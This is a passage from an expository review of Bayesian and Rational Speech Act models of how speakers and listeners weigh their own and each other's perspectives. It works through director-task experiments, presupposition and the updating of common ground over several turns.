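Any weight between the extremes produces both effects to some degree, so the two experiments no longer seem contradictory, but they reveal little about the weight's value. The match between 0.22 and the 23% of trials in which listeners reached for the hidden object is a coincidence of the numbers chosen for the example. The formula gives degrees of belief, and predicting how often listeners reach for an object requires a further assumption about how they act on those beliefs.

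The weight w measures how much the listener uses the shared view, not how certain he is about what the director can see. A listener who hid the candle himself is certain that the director can't see it, but his w can still be below 1, in which case he gives the hidden candle some consideration.

### Speakers

A speaker already knows which object she means, so she does not need Bayes' rule to find it. She only has to choose a phrase, and she can mix the phrases that suit the two views:

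P(RE | object) = v × P(RE | object, own) + (1 − v) × P(RE | object, partner's)

Here v is the weight on her own view. Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller (2016), in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, tested this weighting with objects that look like something else, such as a crayon in the shape of a Lego block. They demonstrated each object's use to 80 speakers. Half of the speakers had a partner who watched too, while the rest had a partner who faced away and wore headphones, and so would take the crayon for a Lego block.

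Speakers then had to name an ordinary object beside the misleading one. If it was an ordinary crayon, a speaker who knew what the misleading object really was could count two crayons and might say "the longish crayon", though her uninformed partner needed only "the crayon". If it was an ordinary Lego block, the partner would take both objects for Lego blocks and need the extra detail. Mozuraitis and colleagues used the other conditions to work out how often each view alone should lead speakers to add a detail.

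| Object to name, partner uninformed | Speaker's own view alone | Partner's view alone | What speakers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crayon | 100% | 26% | 65% |
| Ordinary Lego block | 84% | 89% | 94% |

The best fit gave the partner's view a weight of 0.47 and the speaker's own view 0.53, but any weight on the partner's view between 0.25 and 0.65 was consistent with the data. Requiring one weight to predict two results is a weak test, although Mozuraitis and colleagues regard it as a real one. The Lego prediction lies between 84% and 89% whatever the weight, so the crayon result alone determines the weight, and almost any crayon percentage between 26 and 100 would have yielded a weight.

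The experiment does show that speakers adapted. They added a detail to "the Lego" 94% of the time for partners who did not know about the odd crayon and 75% of the time for partners who did. For "the crayon", the rates were 65% and 92%.

### The same people in both roles

Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller, in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* (2020), fitted the model to 76 pairs of people who took turns as speaker and listener. Each person saw six shared objects, one private object, and a black square in place of the partner's private object.

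Speakers used a size word for 8% of objects that had no counterpart of another size and for 98% of objects with one that both people could see. If only the speaker could see the second banana, they still said "the big banana" 66% of the time. The weight v on the speaker's own view has to satisfy

0.66 = v × 0.98 + (1 − v) × 0.08

which gives 0.64. To see what such a weight would mean for Ana, suppose that it also applied to names. Going by what she knows, she would say "the bridge" nine times in ten, and going by what a beginner knows, one time in ten. With a weight of 0.64 on her own view, she would say it 61% of the time to someone who she is certain has never heard of a bridge. A better estimate of Ben's knowledge would not help her, because her estimate is already right.

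Ryskin and colleagues used listeners' eye movements in a version of the duck trial. They assumed that the proportion of trials in which people looked at an object equals the probability the model gives it.

| Weight on one's own view | Whole session | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Listening | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Both speakers and listeners gave more weight to the speaker's view. This division of labour makes sense, since listeners who expect speakers to talk from their own point of view should adopt that point of view. People also moved towards their partner's view as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned what the other role was like.

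The speaking figures are more reliable than the listening figures. Ryskin and colleagues warn that they estimated the two weights differently, so 0.64 and 0.27 may not be on the same scale. The listening model also fitted nearly as well when the speaking weight replaced its own, explaining 50% of the variation in looks instead of 55%. The fitted listening weight fell by half, but a direct analysis of the eye movements found no evidence that they had changed during the session.

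Speakers differed widely. For 18 of the 152 people, the equation gave an impossible weight, below 0 or above 1. Ryskin and colleagues attributed these values to noise and excluded those people. They found no pattern in the remaining differences. Partners' speaking weights were unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). Predictions of where people looked got worse when they were based on the habits of the listener's actual partner instead of the average speaker's, and also when each person's own speaking weight was used to predict how that person listened. The data therefore give no sign that the weight is a stable personal trait, or that people adjust it to a partner over 288 trials. However, the individual estimates are rough, because each person had only 16 critical trials in each role.

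### Blending or alternating

The model does not explain why the weight should be 0.64 rather than 0.3. Egocentric errors vary a good deal between versions of the director task. Barr's review, *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, reports error rates of 40–50% for a computerised version without feedback, about twice those in the original. In another version, where the hidden and shared objects fitted the words equally well, 65% of listeners asked at least once which one the director meant, but Asian participants did not show this pattern. The model can describe each result with a different weight, but only after the weight has been fitted to the data.

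Mozuraitis and colleagues suggest some reasons why the weight on one's own view is above zero. Suppressing that view may take effort, and other researchers have tried to derive the weight from this effort. A speaker also can't be sure of her partner's view, so she may do well to hedge. For example, a partner who looks closely at the odd crayon might notice that it is a crayon. Listeners have a similar reason, since a director's wording can suggest that he knows more about the hidden cells than he should.

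The formula also cannot show that anybody blends two views. A speaker with a weight of 0.64 may consult both views every time and let her own count for more. But she would produce the same percentages if she spoke purely from her own view in 64% of trials and purely from her partner's in the rest, which is exactly what the equation for speaking describes. The group average would also be the same if 64% of people always used their own view and the rest never did. The wide spread of individual weights rules out that split between people, but not alternation within each person.

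Researchers would need to measure single trials to tell whether a listener blends the two views or alternates between them. A listener who blends should be a little unsure in every candle trial, while one who alternates should respond quickly in all of them, correctly in most and incorrectly in the others.

### What early looks can show

Barr, one of the researchers on the candle experiment, accepts two criticisms of it. The hidden candle fitted the director's words better than the correct one did. There was also no trial in which both people could see the smallest candle, so the experiment could not show that listeners begin with their own view and ignore the director's. To show that, a hidden candle would have to attract as many early looks as a shared one.

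Later experiments added such trials and found that hidden objects attract fewer looks from the start. Barr questions how to interpret this result, because listeners can see which cells are closed and can start watching the shared objects before the director speaks. A shared candle may therefore already be getting more looks than a hidden one when the director says "candle". Barr distinguishes access to common ground, which these early looks demonstrate, from integration, in which common ground changes how people process the word itself. To detect integration, a researcher has to subtract the looks that a hidden or shared object gets even when it does not fit the word.

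On Barr's reading, several key studies show the same pattern. Listeners first favour the shared objects, then look at whatever fits the word, even if it is hidden, and common ground sometimes has a further effect later. Barr concludes that listeners may process words without using what they know about the speaker, and that models in which all sources of information combine from the start cannot easily explain this pattern.

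But Bayes' rule can produce something close to the first two steps. If common ground affects only the prior, a hidden object starts with lower odds than a shared one. A word that fits both then multiplies the odds of each by the same likelihood ratio, so it has the same effect in either cell. The two-domain model differs from this only where the shared view changes the likelihood, as when "big" suggests the duck because the speaker knows of just one box. Barr's objection is also weaker there, because both people could see the big duck and the big box, and Heller and colleagues found no difference between the conditions in where listeners were looking before the size word could have had an effect.

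### When two views contradict each other

In the usual director task, the director knows less than the listener but believes nothing false. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, made the two views conflict. Speaker and listener looked at the same screen while the speaker prepared a description such as "the large bone". She then turned away, and one picture changed into another before she spoke. The change could add or remove a second pair of objects that differed in size, so the speaker might remember one such pair while the listener saw two, or the reverse.

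With one pair, the word "large" is enough to identify the bone, but with two the listener has to wait for the noun. If listeners combine their own view with the shared view, and respond faster the surer they are, their speed when the views conflict should fall between their speeds in the other two cases. The figures are average response times in milliseconds from the second experiment, which had 32 listeners.

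| | Listener sees one pair | Listener sees two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker saw one pair | 963 | 1,075 |
| Speaker saw two pairs | 1,088 | 1,034 |

Both conflicting cases took longer than 1,034, the longest time a mixture allows. The first experiment, with letters and symbols, showed the same pattern. Listeners chose correctly about 98% of the time when the change had made the speaker's description misleading, so they had kept track of it.

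The result also counts against the idea that listeners alternate between the two views, because an average of quick and slow trials would also fall in between. Barr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who notice that the difference matters may stop drawing inferences from size words and wait for the noun, or they may be able to hold only one of two incompatible views at a time and lose time switching between them.

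The mixture model may still be right about hidden objects, where the speaker's view is part of the listener's and the listener doesn't have to replace anything. But people often hold conflicting beliefs, as Ana and Ben did when she thought the square box was the bridge and he knew it was the flat one. The speakers with the odd crayon allowed for a partner's false belief, but they had time to plan what to say, while these listeners had about a second.

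### Keeping track of differences

The experiments so far test how far people stick to what they share. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, argue that people need to track more than shared knowledge. To tell Ben something, Ana has to judge that he doesn't know it yet. To ask him something, she has to judge that he knows it and she doesn't. On their theory, each person represents her own knowledge and her partner's separately, and a process compares the two throughout the conversation, registering similarities and differences.

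Some rival theories don't include a separate representation of the partner. Pickering and Garrod, for example, suggest that people tag items in their own picture of the situation as shared with a particular person. Ana could tag "the flat box is the bridge" as shared with Ben, but she couldn't tag something that Ben knows and she doesn't, because it isn't in her picture. The table shows four things that might come up in their call.

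| Subject | Does Ana know? | Probability that Ben knows | What Ana should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which box is the bridge | Yes | 0.95 | Say "the bridge" |
| That the bridge must restart before the router | Yes | 0.10 | Tell him |
| The colour of the light on the bridge | No | 0.95 | Ask him |
| Whether the provider has a fault | No | 0.10 | Look it up |

A model that stores only the probability of common ground would assign a high value to the first and a value near zero to the other three, although each calls for a different move. The third is the hardest to represent. Ana doesn't know whether the light is green, so a probability for "Ben knows that it is green" isn't enough. She needs a probability that Ben knows the answer, whatever it is.

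The two-domain model also leaves out objects that only the speaker can see. Mozuraitis and colleagues note that in the usual director task, the shared domain and the director's own view contain the same objects, so those experiments cannot show whether listeners use the shared domain or the director's view. The two differ in Ryskin and colleagues' displays, where black squares marked places in which the listener knew the speaker could see something but did not know what it was. To fit the data, the researchers had to include an unknown object in the speaker's view. They gave it a 0.05 prior probability of being the object the speaker meant, and a 0.34 probability that she would use a size word for it.

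Under the theory, one weight is also unlikely to suit a whole conversation. Instructions such as "pick up the big duck" usually concern things that both people can see, and the fitted weights all come from such tasks. A question usually concerns what only the listener knows. When Ana asks "what colour is the light?", Ben has to answer from his own view, and putting a weight of 0.7 on the shared view would make that harder.

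## Inferring what a speaker knows from how she speaks

In the director task, the listener knows in advance what the speaker can see, but outside the laboratory he often has to infer what she knows from her words. Suppose Ben has a white router on his desk and an old black one in a drawer, and Ana says "restart the white router". If she knew only about the one on the desk, she could have just said "the router". Her use of "white" suggests that she also knows about the one in the drawer.

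### The Rational Speech Act model

Most probabilistic models of such inferences build on the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. The model's listener works out what a speaker means by considering what she would have said if she had meant something else. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model in three equations, one for each level of reasoning. In these equations, s is what the speaker means, such as a particular object, and u is what she says.

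1. Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [1 if u is true of s, otherwise 0]
2. Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)))
3. Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

The literal listener rules out any object the words don't fit. The speaker imagines this listener and prefers words that would lead him to the right object and take little effort to say. The parameter α sets how strongly she prefers such words. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the speaker would choose those words as the likelihood.

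Suppose there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can say only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". All the words take the same effort to say, all the objects are equally likely beforehand, and α is 1. She says "blue".

| Object | Literal listener's probability after "blue" | Chance that a speaker who means it says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's probability after "blue" |
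|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue circle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who means the blue circle could say "circle", which identifies it for certain, so she says "blue" only one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square has no word that identifies it, since "blue" and "square" each leave two candidates. A listener who hears "blue" therefore favours the square. With α at 4, the speaker would hardly ever say "blue" for the circle, and the probability of the square would rise to 0.89. The prior can also outweigh this inference. At the original α, a listener who had thought the circle twice as likely as the square would still favour the circle after hearing "blue", at 0.57.

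### Meaning and knowledge together

This version assumes that both people know which objects are there. To drop that assumption, the modeller adds a variable k for what the speaker knows, and the listener infers it along with her meaning:

L₁(s, k | u) ∝ P(k) × P(s | k) × S₁(u | s, k)

The listener considers each combination of what the speaker might mean and what she might know, and estimates how likely she would be to choose these words in each case. In an example from Scontras and colleagues, somebody says that John ate some of the pizza. If the speaker looked in the box, some pizza is left, because she would have said "all" had the box been empty. If she saw only a plate with crumbs on it, she could say only "some", so the box may be empty.

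The same reasoning applies to a grid in the director task. Both people can see a blue cup, and a red cup sits in a cell that is closed on the director's side. The director asks for "the blue cup". The phrase can only mean one object, but it is an odd choice if she thinks there is only one cup. Suppose the listener gives a probability of 0.10 that she knows about the red cup, perhaps because she saw the grid earlier. Suppose also that she would say "the blue cup" with probability 0.8 if she knew and 0.2 if she didn't. Then

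P(she knows | "the blue cup") = (0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.31

If she had said "the cup" instead, the probability would have fallen to 0.03. The listener now estimates common ground from each phrase, whereas it was given in the two-domain model in the last section.

### How much an adjective reveals

The 0.2 matters a great deal because many people mention colours when they don't need to. *Joint inferences of speakers' beliefs and referents based on how they speak* (Rubio-Fernandez and Jara-Ettinger, 2018) presents a model in which the listener infers three things from each phrase: which object the speaker means, what she knows about the display, and how prone she is to adding redundant words. The third inference keeps the listener from reading too much into the adjectives of a speaker who always uses them.

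They first asked 50 people which of two phrases an average speaker would use for various shapes. When there were two triangles of different colours, people chose the ambiguous "the triangle" only 5.5% of the time. When there was just one shape, their choices of whether to mention its colour were used to set the model's prior for redundancy. Under this prior, the average chance of an unneeded colour word is 55%, but most of the weight is on speakers who nearly always add one or hardly ever do. The listener can therefore learn a lot from a single phrase about which kind of speaker he is hearing.

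We can apply these figures to the cup example, again starting from 0.10. Suppose the display also contains a single yellow star, which the director mentioned a moment earlier.

| How she referred to the only star | Probability that she knows about the red cup, after "the blue cup" |
|---|---|
| She has not mentioned it | 0.16 |
| "The star" | 0.32 |
| "The yellow star" | 0.12 |

"The blue cup" is worth much more from a speaker who has just left out a colour she didn't need.

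In the main experiment, 60 online participants saw pairs of displays with four coloured shapes each. A virtual speaker, who always tried to be helpful, could see only three of the four positions and didn't know she had a blind spot, which was in the same corner of both displays. She used one phrase per display to refer to a shape, and participants judged which shape she meant in each and which corner she couldn't see.

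In one pair of displays, the speaker says "the circle" about a display with circles at the bottom left and top right. She presumably sees only one of them, but the phrase doesn't show which. In the other display she mentions a shape's colour, and the only other shape of that kind is at the bottom left. She apparently added the colour to tell the two apart, so she can see the bottom left corner. Participants concluded that she meant the bottom left circle in the first display and that her blind spot was at the top right. Like the model, they were not certain, because she might have been careless.

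The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.95 for the blind spot and 0.99 for the shapes she meant. The 0.99 is weak evidence for the model, because a version that drew no inference from the presence or absence of colour words did equally well. In most displays, the phrase fitted only one shape. For the blind spot, that version reached only 0.55, so people were getting information from the colour words. However, the instructions told participants that there was a blind spot and asked them to find it, so the experiment shows that people can draw these inferences but not how often they do so unprompted. Participants were also not asked how redundant they thought the speaker was.

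### Another reading of the director task

Rubio-Fernandez and Jara-Ettinger argue that the director task assumes a speaker will refer only to what she can see, which rarely holds in everyday talk because people constantly mention things that are out of sight. A listener who looks at a closed cell may be considering whether the director knows what is in it, and so using perspective-taking rather than failing to. They cite an earlier experiment by Rubio-Fernández in which a director's unnecessary colour word led listeners to suspect that she knew about the hidden object.

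For a single phrase, this account can give the same probabilities as the two-domain model. In the candle example, a weight of 0.3 on the listener's own view gave the hidden candle a probability of 0.22. The probability is the same if the listener relies entirely on the director's view but thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she knows about all three candles. We therefore cannot tell from a fitted weight whether he is failing to set aside his own view or is unsure what she knows.

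The two accounts differ once the listener has more evidence. Suppose the director earlier asked for "the cup" when a second cup was hidden, and the listener thinks that if she knew about one hidden object, she would know about them all. With the likelihoods above, his probability that she knows about the hidden objects falls from 0.3 to 0.10, and his probability that she means the hidden candle falls from 0.22 to 0.07. With a fixed weight, the second probability would stay at 0.22.

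This explanation accounts for lingering glances better than outright mistakes. In Keysar and colleagues' 2000 study, listeners who had hidden the objects themselves still sometimes reached for the wrong one, though they had little reason to think the director knew what was there. Good performance is also hard to interpret, because a listener can avoid every mistake by ignoring the closed cells, without thinking about the director.

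### What the speaker took for granted

A speaker's words can also show what she thinks is already shared. If Ana says "the bridge hasn't stopped dropping the connection", Ben learns that it was dropping the connection before, even if nobody had told him. Linguists call this a presupposition, and the puzzle is why negating the sentence doesn't remove it. "John didn't dance" leaves open whether he moved, but "John didn't stop smoking" seems to imply that he used to smoke.

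In *A rational speech-act model of projective content*, Qing, Goodman and Lassiter (2016) give an explanation that uses joint inference. Bob, who has never met John, asks Alice "Does John smoke?", and she says "John did not stop smoking." There are four possible histories, since John may or may not have smoked in the past and may or may not smoke now. The sentence excludes only the one in which he gave up. A literal listener with no other information would pick the right history one time in three. With α at 6, this makes Alice much less likely to choose the sentence, because (1/3)⁶ is 1/729. But if Alice and Bob already share the fact that John used to smoke, the sentence leaves only the history in which he still does.

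Bob therefore infers the history w and the common ground C that Alice was assuming, given the question Q:

L(w, C | u, Q) ∝ P(w) × P(C) × S(u | w, C, Q)

C can be any of the 15 non-empty sets of histories. Qing and colleagues built the model up in four versions.

| Version | What Bob concludes from "John did not stop smoking" |
|---|---|
| No common ground | The three remaining histories are equally likely |
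| All 15 common grounds equally likely beforehand | Almost the same, but that John took up smoking is slightly less likely |
| Common ground built from plain facts about John's past and present | That John took up smoking is very unlikely, but "always smoked" and "never smoked" tie |
| The same, and the question is only whether he smokes now | He used to smoke, and still does |

In the third version, each plain fact, such as "he smoked in the past", enters the common ground with probability 0.4. Alice and Bob are therefore unlikely to share only the strange fact that John's habits changed one way or the other. The sentence could tell Bob that John had started only if that were all they shared. The tie remains because the sentence would be just as informative if they shared the fact that John doesn't smoke now, in which case it would tell Bob that John never smoked.

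Bob's question breaks the tie. If he wants to know only whether John smokes now, and he and Alice already both know that John doesn't, then Alice has nothing to tell him, and the model lets her stay silent without penalty. Her sentence is worth saying only if she took John's past smoking for granted. The inference should also disappear when the question changes. If Bob has noticed John chewing a pencil and asks whether John recently stopped smoking, a "no" doesn't suggest that John ever smoked.

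The result depends on the prior over common grounds. Qing and colleagues chose this prior because it seemed plausible, and they admit it is probably too simple. It is also doubtful that the listener is inferring common ground. Scontras and Tonhauser, in *Projection without lexically-specified presupposition*, quote a newspaper joke that a squirrel crossing Estonia doesn't know that the country has hundreds of islands. Many readers don't know this either, and the writer needn't think they do. In a collection of natural examples they cite, listeners had to add the presupposed fact to the common ground in 81 of 109 uses of verbs like "know". Scontras and Tonhauser keep the structure of Qing and colleagues' model but replace the common ground with the speaker's private assumptions.

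They also tested its predictions in two experiments, with 873 and 327 people. Participants read a story that ended with a sentence such as "Cole doesn't know that Charley speaks Spanish", then rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that Charley did. Ratings were about 0.35 higher after "doesn't know" than after "doesn't think". In the first experiment, they were also 0.16 higher when the story made the fact more plausible, but the question under discussion made no difference. The second experiment presented that question much more prominently, and ratings were 0.14 higher when it was about what Cole believed than when it was about whether Charley spoke Spanish, though the difference was not significant for "know" alone.

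Under the first version, Ana's remark about the bridge is evidence to Ben that she thinks he already knew about the dropped connections, so he might mention that he didn't. Under the second, it shows only that she believes they happened.

### Common ground as the prior

Earlier dealings with a speaker also affect what a listener expects her to mean. In the RSA model, these expectations can go into the prior P(s), while the likelihood covers her choice of words or gestures. Bohn, Tessler and Frank measured the prior and the likelihood separately, then tested whether Bayes' rule predicts how people combine them (*Integrating Common Ground and Informativeness in Pragmatic Word Learning*, 2019).

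In one online game, a cartoon animal stands between two tables. One has a toy of type A, and the other has a type A and a type B. The animal turns to the table with both and asks for a toy by a made-up name, such as "the dax". If it wanted A, it could have turned to the table with only an A, so it probably wants B. The 40 participants in the first experiment chose B more often than chance. In the second, with 80 people, the clue was that the animal had earlier said it liked one toy, or that one toy had appeared while it was away. People tended to choose the liked or new toy, and did so more when the same animal came back than when a different one did.

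The third experiment combined the clues, which could agree or conflict. With α at 1, the gesture alone gives B a probability of 0.75. Suppose the animal's earlier remarks make the toy it likes four times as likely as the other. If it likes B, the probability of B rises to 0.92. If it likes A, the probability of B falls to 0.43, which should leave the listener nearly undecided.

Bohn and colleagues made their predictions from the first two experiments and fit only the rate of random answers. They compared the full model with one that left out the animal's history and one that left out the gesture.

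| | Third experiment | Fourth experiment, with clues of varying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 121 | 453 |
| Correlation between full model and choices | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Evidence for full model over one without history | 2 × 10⁷⁹ to 1 | 4 × 10⁷⁴ to 1 |
| Evidence for full model over one without the gesture | 2 × 10³⁴ to 1 | 2 × 10⁸⁴ to 1 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 27% | 28% |

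These ratios are very large, but the rival models are weak because each ignores something that had already affected people's choices in the first two experiments. No rival used both clues in a different way, such as following whichever seemed stronger. People also partly assumed that if one animal liked a toy, a different animal would too, so some of what the model treats as common ground with one speaker was a general impression that the toy was good.

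Children seem to combine the clues too. In *Predicting Pragmatic Cue Integration in Adults' and Children's Inferences*, Bohn, Tessler and colleagues gave the task to 243 children aged three to five, and again the full model explained the choices better than models that left out one source. (The article also reports on 694 adults, but they appear to be the same people as in the earlier experiments.) Bohn and colleagues assume that whatever happens in front of both parties becomes common ground, and they measure its effect on the prior instead of deriving it. The model therefore explains how a listener uses common ground, but not how he and the speaker build it.

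### Dividing the effort

The two-domain model did not explain why people give their partner's view a particular weight. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, derive the weight from what each person expects the other to do. Ben has to keep track of which boxes Ana knows about if she says only "the small one", but not if she always describes boxes in full.

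The director in these experiments has a problem that earlier models overlooked. She sees some closed cells and knows that there may be objects behind them that would fit her words. She can't see them, so in the model she averages over what each might contain:

U(u) = Σ P(h) × log L₀(target | u, visible objects and h) − cost(u)

Here h is a possible hidden object. Suppose objects vary in shape, colour and texture, with four kinds of each, that the target is a blue checked star, and that one of the other 63 possible objects is hidden at random. If the listener ignores that the speaker can't see the hidden object, "the star" fails half the time when that object is also a star, so it succeeds 88% of the time overall. "The blue star" succeeds 98% of the time, and "the blue checked star" always does. If he takes her view into account, "the star" is enough. How much she should say therefore depends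 on how much weight she expects him to give her view.

Each person in the model mixes this careful way of thinking with one that ignores the difference in views, and each is unsure of the other's mixture. A weight w on the partner's view costs effort in proportion to its size, so the best weight is the one that maximises

(chance that the listener picks the right object) − β × w

where β is the price of the effort. If β is zero, both people should give their partner's view full weight, and if it is high enough, they should give it none. At β = 0.2 in Hawkins and colleagues' simulation, the best weights were 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener. The speaker's figure is exactly where she switches from "the square" to "the blue square". A little less effort would change nothing she says, and a little more would be wasted until she reached the next, longer phrase at 0.72.

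The model shows how a weight between 0 and 1 can be sensible. It does not predict which weight people will use in a given task, because nobody has measured β separately. It makes the testable predictions that speakers will say more when cells are closed, and that people will adjust their effort as they learn how much effort their partner is making.

### Do directors say more?

In the first experiment, 83 pairs played over text chat. The director saw a grid of objects and typed a message to identify one of them. In half of the trials, curtains hid two cells from the director. When no visible object shared the target's shape, directors used 1.3 more words on average if there were curtains. When there were no curtains, a visible object of the same shape added only 0.6 words. Most of the extra words described texture or colour. The words prompted by the curtains never helped, because the experimenters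 hadn't hidden any objects of the target's shape, but the directors couldn't know that.

The experiment supports the first claim, but the fitted weight was close to 1. A model in which directors always allowed fully for hidden objects did better than the mixture. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter. That is possible, but one can explain any weight near 1 after the fact by assuming a low β.

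The result also makes it harder to infer what a director knows when she says "the blue cup". She may add "blue" because she has seen the red cup, or because she hasn't and wants to be safe. If closed cells make a director who doesn't know about the red cup say "the blue cup" 60% of the time instead of 20%, the listener's probability that she knows about it should fall from 0.31 to 0.13.

### Were the scripted directors unhelpful?

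The second experiment repeated a 2003 version of the director task with 116 pairs. In one condition, directors had to use the original script's wording for the critical objects, such as "the tape" when the grid held both a cassette and a roll of sticky tape, one of which was hidden from the director. In the other condition, directors wrote whatever they liked.

| | Scripted wording | Directors' own wording |
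|---|---|---|
| Listeners who moved the hidden object, per critical trial | 51% | 20% |
| How well the phrase fitted the right object, compared with the hidden one | About equally well, or worse | Much better |

Directors who chose their own words wrote phrases like "the clear audio cassette tape", though they could see only one object that anyone would call tape. Across objects and conditions, the better a phrase fitted the right object compared with the hidden one, the fewer mistakes listeners made (a correlation of −0.81). Hawkins and colleagues conclude that listeners in the earlier studies may have reasonably relied on a level of help that scripted directors did not give.

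This is a good reason not to treat the original error rates as a measure of how people do in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence for the division of labour itself, because any listener who gives his own view some weight will make more mistakes with an ambiguous phrase. The better test is whether listeners adjust. Mistakes fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. But under the model, listeners with scripted directors should improve more, since they have more to learn about how little help they will get, and there was no sign of this (p = 0.79). Practice could also explain the improvement, because listeners found out whenever they made a mistake and had to try again.

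### Two routes to the same answer

A listener who picks the right object may have reasoned about what the speaker knows or may just have ignored the closed cells. In a 2026 conference abstract, Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues propose *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference* that gives each route a share:

L(object | u) = (1 − ρ) × L_shared(object | u, b) + ρ × Σ L_joint(object, b′ | u)

In the first route, a literal listener considers only the objects that both people can see, given the marked blind spot b. In the second, the listener infers the object and the blind spot together, as in Rubio-Fernandez and Jara-Ettinger's model, then sums over every possible blind spot b′ to get a probability for each object. The share ρ varies from person to person and with what they were doing beforehand.

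Their two planned experiments use the same test after different training. In one, the display marks the cell that the speaker can't see, so listeners can ignore it. In the other, listeners have to work out its position from what the speaker says over five trials. In some test trials the speaker then asks for, say, "the orange fish" when she should be able to see only one fish. Both routes lead to the same fish, so the researchers will measure response times and ask afterwards whether listeners suspected anything. They expect slower responses and more suspicion after the second kind of training. The abstract reports no results yet. The model also has no route in which listeners follow only their own view, so it is not clear how it would explain those who went for an object they had themselves hidden from the director.

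## Updating common ground over several turns

The models in the last section interpret one remark, or a few remarks by one speaker, but Ana and Ben take turns throughout a phone call. The obvious extension is to run the RSA model once per remark and use each posterior as the next prior. This can be enough to model someone who only observes. In *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, Achimova, Eisemann and Butz showed people which object a listener picked after hearing an ambiguous word, four times in a row, and asked what the listener's preferences might be. A model that carried its posteriors forward predicted the answers better than one that started over on each trial.

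A speaker also has to decide what to say. In the RSA model, she starts with a given meaning, such as the blue square, and only has to find words for it. Ana has to choose the meaning too, and a model with no record of the call might have her tell Ben to restart the bridge on every turn. She also needs to estimate what she and Ben share, separately from what she herself believes. If she treated all her beliefs as shared, she would never have a reason to tell him anything.

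### Anderson's update loop

Anderson (2021), in *Tell Me Everything You Know*, built a system with both parts. Two participants, A and B, are trying to work out which of several possible worlds is the real one. The basic version goes as follows:

1. Give A and B a private belief each, in the form of a probability distribution over the worlds.
2. Set the common ground, a third distribution over the same worlds, to uniform, because nobody has said anything yet.
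3. Make A the speaker and B the listener.
4. Draw a world at random from the speaker's beliefs, so that a world she thinks 70% likely comes up seven times in ten. This is the world she will describe.
5. Choose a remark with the RSA speaker equation, using the common ground as her picture of what the listener believes.
6. Use the RSA listener equation to work out which worlds the remark suggests, with the common ground as the prior.
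7. Move the common ground part of the way towards that result.
8. Swap the roles and go back to step 4.

The learning rate sets how far the common ground moves in step 7, and Anderson mostly uses 0.2. A small rate limits the damage when the listener misinterprets a remark, and it suits meanings that take several turns to convey. Anderson describes the update in words, as discounting the listener's posterior by the learning rate and adding the result to the old probabilities. The simplest formula that does this and keeps the probabilities summing to 1 is the weighted average that Liu and colleagues used for the photo conversations, here with 0.8 on the old common ground and 0.2 on the listener's posterior.

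### Four remarks about four people

Each of the four worlds in Anderson's simulations is a different person the conversation could be about. Ina and Katie study astronomy, and Nancy and Sally study German. Ina and Sally like being indoors, and Katie and Nancy like being outdoors. In one run, A thinks the person is Nancy and B thinks it is Katie.

Anderson plots the results as bars. The numbers below are hand calculations from the equations, using the weighted average, an α of 1 and only four possible remarks (humanity, science, indoors and outdoors).

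| Turn | Remark | Ina | Katie | Nancy | Sally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, A | "They study a humanity" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2, B | "They like being outdoors" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 3, A | "They study a humanity" | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4, B | "They study a science" | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

A's first remark fits Nancy and Sally, so the listener's posterior gives each of them 0.5. Nancy's share of the common ground rises to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.30, and Katie's drops to 0.20. B then says "outdoors" because he has Katie in mind. The remark fits both Katie and Nancy, but the common ground already favours Nancy, so the listener gives her 0.65 and Katie 0.35. B's second remark distinguishes between the two, and Katie regains some of her share.

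Anderson wants the entropy of the common ground to fall in a successful conversation. Here it falls from 2 bits to 1.86 after the third remark, then rises to 1.95 after the fourth because A and B really disagree.

Anderson's step differs from Bayes' rule in letting a world regain probability, so A and B can correct each other without going back over the conversation. If the listener's posterior simply replaced the common ground, A's first remark would reduce Katie's probability to zero, and B's last remark would leave no one. But Bayes' rule can also let a world regain probability if the likelihoods allow for mistakes. Suppose that each remark is true nine times in ten, and that A's second "humanity" adds nothing because A has already said it. The four remarks then give Katie and Nancy 0.45 each, and Ina and Sally 0.05 each. This is a fair summary of the conversation, in which A and B agree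 that the person likes being outdoors but disagree about the subject.

The weighted average gives a much vaguer answer because it keeps 0.8 of the old distribution at every step. After four remarks, the initial uniform distribution still makes up 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the common ground. The fourth remark has a weight of 0.2 and the first only 0.10, so earlier remarks lose weight even if nobody has questioned them. The update matches Bayes' rule only for an unusual listener, who concludes after every remark that there is an 80% chance it was unrelated to the facts, however well it fits with everything else.

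### One common ground or two

The basic version has a single common ground that both participants consult. Anderson points out that this assumes the listener always identifies the world the speaker meant. A second version gives each participant a separate copy. After a remark, the speaker updates her copy by simulating a listener who knows only the common ground, while the real listener updates his using his own beliefs as the prior.

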